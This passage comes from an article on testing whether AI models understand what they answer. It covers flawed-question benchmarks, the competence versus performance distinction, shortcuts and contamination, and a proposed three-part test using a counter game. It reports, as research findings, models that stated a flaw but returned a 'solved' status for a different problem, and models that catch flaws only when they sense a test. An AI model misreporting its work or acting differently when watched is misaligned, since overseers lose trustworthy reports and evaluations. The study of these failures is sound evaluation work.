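GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at solving problems doesn't explain these differences. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate, well-posed problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed ones.

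Thirteen of the models rarely rejected the sound versions, and 275 of their 279 rejections named the flaw that the researchers had planted, so they were not simply objecting more often. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected 14 sound problems and 10 flawed ones, always because the sums were too hard to do by hand. Counting only the rejections of flawed problems would have made those 10 look like a modest success.

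Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a total of 12 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 of them then solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". The researchers used AI raters to classify these replies and checked the numbers separately. If "Noah took two of each" is a good answer to the question about Moses, these replies also deserve credit for noticing the flaw. The reported status is still wrong, and a program that read only the status would forward a solution to a different problem from the one set.

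The labels offered to the models also affected the result. Yang and Wang retested four models with the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to name the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three solved fewer sound ones.

People, like programs, can miss an objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false claims in five languages and found that models that object tend to do so indirectly and mix in some agreement. Its study with 300 people found that such replies may fail to correct the mistake.

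### Refusing nonsense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench rewards models for objecting bluntly. Its 100 questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in meaningless ways. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one that asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense.

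Arena, a site that compares AI models, tested 88 models and settings and found that they clearly pushed back on mis-posed questions between 2% and 91% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the top eleven places. The best model from another company, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, scored 78%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 48%. Turning on extended reasoning lowered the score for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever they are given, so they use the extra effort to construct an answer.

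The benchmark's scores partly reflect how a model words its reply, as well as whether it notices the problem. A talk published by AI Engineer includes a Gemini reply that says the question doesn't strictly make sense, then calls the two things the question mentions "strong proxy variables" for the quality of a company's code. That reply deserves a low mark, but one that explained the nonsense and then answered a sensible related question would also lose marks for engaging. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark confuses detecting nonsense with a style of refusal. The three judges also disagree on one reply in five, and the benchmark includes no sound questions to test whether models object to those too.

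The engineering results give another reason for caution. Claude models did best on BullshitBench, but Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 accepted most of the problems about impossible beams and disks, while OpenAI's recent models rejected nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because these are mostly different versions from those on Arena's list. Still, a model has to work out how the beam behaves to reject the gauge reading, while it can doubt that fonts drive earnings without knowing any accounting.

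### An Erdős problem with the wrong wording

Outside benchmarks, even the person asking a question may not know it is flawed. A public website collects the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to prove problem 124 as the website worded it. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain bases, without repeating a power of the same base. The wording allowed the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. This makes the problem much easier, and the proof did not cover the harder version that excludes zeroth powers.

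Aristotle correctly answered the question as the website worded it, but it was the wrong question for the mathematicians' purpose. Lean could not have caught this because the proof matched the wording. An expert who saw a famous problem solved so easily would probably have reread the wording. To earn the same credit as that expert, a system would have to say that the problem was suspiciously easy or ask whether Erdős had meant to allow 1.

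### No grasp, or a habit of answering

A model that answers a flawed question may not recognize the flaw, or it may have learned in training that every question gets an answer. If a benchmark gives one mark for a right answer and none for anything else, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I can't answer". And if every practice problem has a solution, a model that reaches a contradiction has probably made a mistake rather than found a flaw in the problem.

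Wagner's results suggest that small models fail to recognise false premises, rather than recognising them but not mentioning them. If Qwen2.5-7B had recognised the false premises, permission to object should have made it object more often to those questions than to sound ones, but it objected to both equally often. The probe scores weaken this conclusion a little, since something in the network did distinguish the two kinds of question, but the model could not use that distinction when asked.

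Recent large models, by contrast, seem to notice flaws in questions without always objecting to them. Fable 5.1 wrote that the faulty gauge was inconsistent, so it almost certainly noticed the problem. Renaming the same verdict would not have raised rejections so much if the models had missed the flaws. The gap between Qwen's general and mathematical versions also suggests that practice at solving problems makes models less likely to object. FaultyScience fits this explanation too, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows how often those models would have found an issue in a sound question.

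Ahn and colleagues think language models struggle to notice mis-posed questions because they write one piece of text at a time, which mixes deciding whether to answer with writing the answer. That can't be the only obstacle, because the model the researchers trained to fix the problem writes the same way.

### When models train for the test

Their remedy, DeIllusionLLM, begins each reply with a marker that commits it either to examining the question or to answering it. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-72B on its own replies, including its answers to faulty questions and its diagnoses of what was wrong with them. Its score on FaultyScience rose from 10.8% to 67.8% without any warning in the question, and its scores on two ordinary reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. Because the model learned only from its own replies, it can't have gained much new knowledge of science, so most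 of the improvement must have come from a greater readiness to object.

Some of that readiness is indiscriminate. Another version, trained on GPT-4's replies, treated about 13% of the questions in one ordinary benchmark as faulty, though none in the other. The trained model also missed flaws. It accepted small gears that weigh −2 kg each, and when asked how many electrons an atom has with its first two levels full, it picked 6 from a list that offered only 2, 4 and 6. Writing a reliable test of bad questions is hard for people too. Ahn and colleagues give the correct answer to the electron question as 8, but it is 10, since the levels hold 2 and 8.

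Training of this kind would ruin a test that contains only flawed questions, because a model could pass by objecting more often or by learning surface signs of a flaw, such as a negative weight or a font in a sentence about earnings. Pairs like Yang and Wang's would be harder to pass in these ways. The two versions of the beam problem differ in one gauge reading, and the reading in the flawed version, 2.84 mm, doesn't look odd. To object to that version and solve the other, a model has to work out that the end of the beam lifts.

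A model trained to object to faulty questions would no longer be objecting of its own accord, but schools also teach pupils to check whether a question makes sense, and we don't hold that against them. The important question is whether the training carries over to other subjects. A tester could train a model on faulty mechanics problems and then give it both faulty and sound chemistry problems. If the model had only learned to object more often, it would reject more of both kinds. If it had learned to check questions against what it knows, it would reject more of the faulty ones and still solve the sound ones.

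## What passing or failing such tests allows one to conclude

Suppose a model has learned to object to faulty mechanics problems but answers faulty chemistry problems without objecting. It may have learned only what a bad mechanics problem looks like, or it may have learned to check questions properly but know too little chemistry to find the faults. Both explanations predict the same score, so a tester can't tell from the score which is right.

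### Competence and performance

Researchers now apply to this problem a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, and performance, the use of that language in real situations. Speakers make false starts and change their minds halfway through a sentence, so a recording of ordinary speech is a poor guide to the grammar they know. Hardly anyone can understand "The key the man the dog bit dropped was mine" at first hearing, because it requires holding too much in memory. But most English speakers know the grammar well enough to work out with a pencil that a dog bit a man, who dropped a key.

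The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Critics had long pointed out that a machine can succeed for the wrong reasons. Firestone thought researchers were neglecting the opposite case, in which a machine has the ability being tested but fails because of some other demand of the test.

One of his examples is a picture of grey bars above a black and white swirl, which a network trained to recognise objects confidently labels "crossword puzzle". The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "school bus" and "bagel", so it can't answer "grey bars above a swirl". Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures of this kind and made them choose from the network's labels too. People picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. The network may still see the picture quite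 differently from a person, but its seemingly absurd answer is no longer good evidence of that.

A model can pass a test by using a shortcut. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how an early language model called BERT did this when choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be able to vote, because nobody who stole a car at 17 should lose full citizenship for life. The choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people on such questions, but researchers noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the correct statement. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

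Shortcuts and awkward answer formats make test results weaker evidence of whether a system understands. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system understands, and that 90% of systems that understand would pass the test. If a shortcut lets 60% of systems that don't understand pass too, a pass raises the tester's estimate only to 60%. If the tester closes the shortcut, so that only 10% of those systems pass, a pass raises the estimate to 90%. Now suppose that 90% of systems that don't understand fail. If an awkward answer format also makes half of the systems that understand fail, a failure lowers the estimate only to 36%. With a format that makes only 10% of them fail, a failure lowers it to 10%.

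### Matching the conditions

Firestone advises treating machines as psychologists treat infants and animals, and making comparisons fair to each species. He describes three ways to do this.

One way to compare machines with people is to give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network call it a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes had to be large enough for people to see before the networks gave the wrong answer, and people who saw the changed pictures briefly also tended to say "dog".

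The second is to give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did with the list of labels. The third is to use different materials when the same ones would be unfair, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks seemed to lack this sharp drop until researchers chose patches to suit the networks.

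Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. People need about six examples to learn one puzzle about whether two shapes are the same, but the best of nine networks still performed close to chance after a million. Firestone compares this result to the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose teachers used sign language because chimpanzees can't pronounce English. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak.

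Giving both sides comparable preparation can also change results for language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better.

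### Right answers by the wrong rule

Results on the ConceptARC benchmark show both kinds of error. Each of its 480 puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for both the resulting grid and the rule.

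OpenAI's o3 answered 75.6% of the puzzles correctly when the grids were given as text, with a number for each colour. People, who saw pictures, answered 73% correctly. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not intended by the puzzle's designers, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the rarest numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

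The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that came with people's correct answers. If all of those rules were also unintended, the human figure would match o3's. That seems unlikely, but the true gap could still be much smaller than 20 points.

When the models saw pictures instead, their scores understated what they had worked out. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right grid for 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has nothing to do with the rule. All three models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

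Millière and Rathkopf warn against judging a method worse just because people wouldn't use it. A network that adds in an unfamiliar way is competent at addition if its method works generally. Claude's rule about rare numbers fails by that standard too, because the numbers are arbitrary codes. Replacing them with red and blue wouldn't change the puzzle for a person, but it could change Claude's answer.

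### Reasons to doubt a pass

A system may pass a test simply because the questions were in its training data. Melanie Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. New questions remove this problem if they are no harder than the old ones. They also have to differ from the old ones in more than names and numbers, because a model may piece together an answer from similar questions.

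Developers can also train a system for the test. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a school inspector whose pupils talk impressively about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. The inspector then learns that the head teacher had guessed the questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years.

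The post's remedy is to vary the tests and keep them secret. One commenter replied that Turing's game already does this, since the interrogator can ask anything. That is a good reply if interrogators use this freedom, but most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, which is easy to predict. A pass is also more convincing if the system's makers built it for something else. The post's example is a program that tracks rats across a city and, to everyone's surprise, can also hold a good conversation.

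Fluent writing can also mislead human graders, a problem Mitchell and Krakauer call the Eliza effect, after the 1960s chatbot. It is most serious for the explanation test, where a smooth but empty answer can look like a good one. A tester can avoid it by grading what follows from the explanation, such as a prediction that can be checked against a known answer, or by testing whether someone who read the explanation can solve new problems without help.

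A questioner can give the answer away. Mitchell's lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse had been watching people's faces to see when to stop. Someone who asks a language model "Are you sure?" only after its mistakes gives it the same kind of help. Testers can prevent this by fixing the follow-up questions in advance or having someone who doesn't know the answers ask them.

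Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, perhaps because its questions are tidier than what people normally type. A model may then check for tricks, and so catch a mis-posed question that it would have answered for a customer. A tester can put the same flawed questions among realistic requests, with typing errors and irrelevant background, and compare the results. If the model catches far fewer flaws in the realistic requests, the exam score overstates how often it notices them when nothing suggests a test.

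### Reasons to doubt a failure

The wording or format of a question can hide what a model knows. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested language models in two ways. They asked the models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because a model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a test of whether models can track false beliefs. A model without further training may give the right ending a higher probability even if it can't reply in the required format. Asking in several ways, or using a measure that needs no reply, removes this difficulty.

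But failing after a change of wording can be evidence that a model doesn't understand a problem. Mitchell describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such irrelevant remarks. Knowing that a small kiwi still counts is part of understanding the problem, so this failure is harder to excuse than one caused by an answer format.

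Models can also fail because of limits on writing or tools, and researchers disagree about when this happens. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a new order. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Letting a model run code tests the two explanations. If it then succeeds, counting was the obstacle, and if it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more plausible.

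A model may also detect the flaw in a question but answer anyway because it has learned that users want an answer. Psychologists face a similar problem when they mark an animal's face and watch whether it uses a mirror to remove the mark. The animal may recognise itself and not mind the mark. For a language model, the control is to ask the question again in a new conversation, mixed with matched questions that have no flaw, and to tell the model that it may object.

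Occasionally, no question can reveal why a system fails. The small network that learned to add numbers wrapping round at 113 had formed a general method before its scores on new sums reached their peak, but memorised answers were still interfering. Researchers discovered this only by examining the network's weights.

### One kind of understanding or several

Even a carefully controlled test may not end disagreement, because people may not agree on what it tests. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

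Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. People build compact models of causes from little data, as astronomers did when they moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. Language models draw on enormous numbers of statistical patterns, which might be a different kind of understanding with its own strengths. Mitchell and Krakauer expected the statistical kind to do best where data is plentiful, and human understanding to do best where data is scarce but causes are clear. That division already looks doubtful, since AI systems have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics, which had no earlier solutions to learn from.

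In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI systems. For example, in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new scrambled boards. It can't have memorised them, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

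Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from completion. It made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where the right response was to do nothing. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. The model failed because easy boards are rare. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. A child learns the easy boards first, so if a child can solve hard boards, nobody would think to check whether the child can handle a finished one.

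*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) offers a more general explanation of uneven abilities. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour, so training a model on that behaviour does little to teach it those functions. One is metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking, which a system probably needs to notice that its usual method doesn't fit a question. Mineault and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly measure what AI systems already do well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing systems in relation to human cognitive abilities, which would make such gaps easier to see.

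The case for keeping a single notion of understanding starts from trust. A hospital that wants a model's help with unusual patients can't test it on those patients in advance. It has to judge whether the model's success on the cases it has tried will carry over, and saying that a doctor understands kidneys makes the same kind of prediction. Mitchell also connects understanding with trust. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with her, says that whether a model really reasons determines what we can trust it to do. Even if there are several kinds of understanding, the hospital still needs to know whether the model's kind is good enough for the next patient.

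Leyton-Brown and Shoham offered their definition partly as an answer to Mitchell and Krakauer. They use one framework for every subject and vary the questions, answers and explanations to suit each one. There is also some statistical evidence for a general ability. *BenchMIRT*, from the American research institute Ai2, analysed how 100 language models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Using no information about what the benchmarks were for, the method found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. But this evidence is about differences between models. If newer models are better at nearly everything, a general dimension will appear even if each model has strange gaps, such as failing on a finished puzzle.

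The two positions are compatible if understanding is always understanding of some subject. A tester can ask whether any system's success will carry over to new problems in kidney medicine without assuming that the answer applies to chess. When a system's abilities are uneven, the tester can't judge its whole mind from a few good answers, although that works well with people. Dennett relied on that method when he compared the Turing test to judging a city by whether it has an orchestra and a Rembrandt.

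### Three tests on one game

A small game is convenient for combining the tests because every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose two players take turns removing one, three or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With two counters left, the player to move loses, since they must take one and leave the other. Seven is also a losing pile. The player can leave six, four or three, and the opponent wins from six by taking four, which leaves two, and from four or three by taking everything. Continuing upwards shows that a pile is losing for the player to move whenever dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2.

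Textbooks cover games like this, so a real tester would draw the permitted moves at random on the day. If a move can remove up to 20 counters, there are about a million possible sets of moves, which makes a stored table of answers like Block's less practical. A short program could still work out every lost pile, so the tester lets people and machines make notes but not run code.

The system must first play the game well, so that later failures can't be explained by poor play. The tester also recruits people who play equally well, and the system passes each test if it does at least as well as they do.

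In the test of mis-posed questions, the tester asks which move wins with 65 counters, although no move does, because 65 is nine sevens plus two. The matching sound question uses 64 counters, where taking one wins. The system gets 50 such pairs, mixed in with ordinary requests for help, and isn't warned that some questions are flawed. It has to object to the flawed questions and solve the sound ones.

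**Explanation.** The system explains why 65 is lost, then predicts what would happen under other rules. For example, if nobody could take four, every move would remove an odd number of counters. A player facing an even pile would always leave an odd one and could never take the last counter, so 64 would be lost. The tester marks both the explanation and the predictions, because a question that works as a keystone for people may not work as one for a machine.

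In the teaching test, the system teaches beginners for half an hour. A week later, they work alone on a version of the game in which a move removes one, two or four counters, so the lost piles are now the multiples of three. A pupil who has only memorised the rule about sevens will think that 14 is lost, while one who has learned to work upwards from small piles will take two and win. Comparison groups practise with an answer key or read transcripts of the system's lessons.

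| Teaching | Explanation | Mis-posed questions | What the results would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The system grasps how the rules decide which piles are lost |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | It understands the game but teaches badly, or its pupils didn't try |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | It can show what it knows but not state it |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | It understands the game but has a habit of answering |
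| Fail | Fail | Pass | It calculates well but has no general account of the game |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | It uses what it knows only when someone asks for it |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Its pupils worked the game out from its moves |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | It plays well without understanding, or the tests don't suit it |

Most of these interpretations need one more check. If a system fails only on the mis-posed questions, the tester can ask in a new conversation whether any move wins with 65 counters, and ask the same about 64. Correct answers to both would suggest that the system failed because of a habit of answering questions as posed. If it fails only at teaching, a human teacher can give the system's explanation to new pupils. If they learn from it, the system's difficulty was in running a lesson.

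Passing all three tests would be good evidence that a system can handle new versions of this game, but much weaker evidence about chess. Bhatia's puzzle is a reason to also try piles of one and zero. A program like AlphaGo, retrained on this game, would fail all three tests because it can't produce a sentence. The tester would then have to change the permitted moves and watch what it played.
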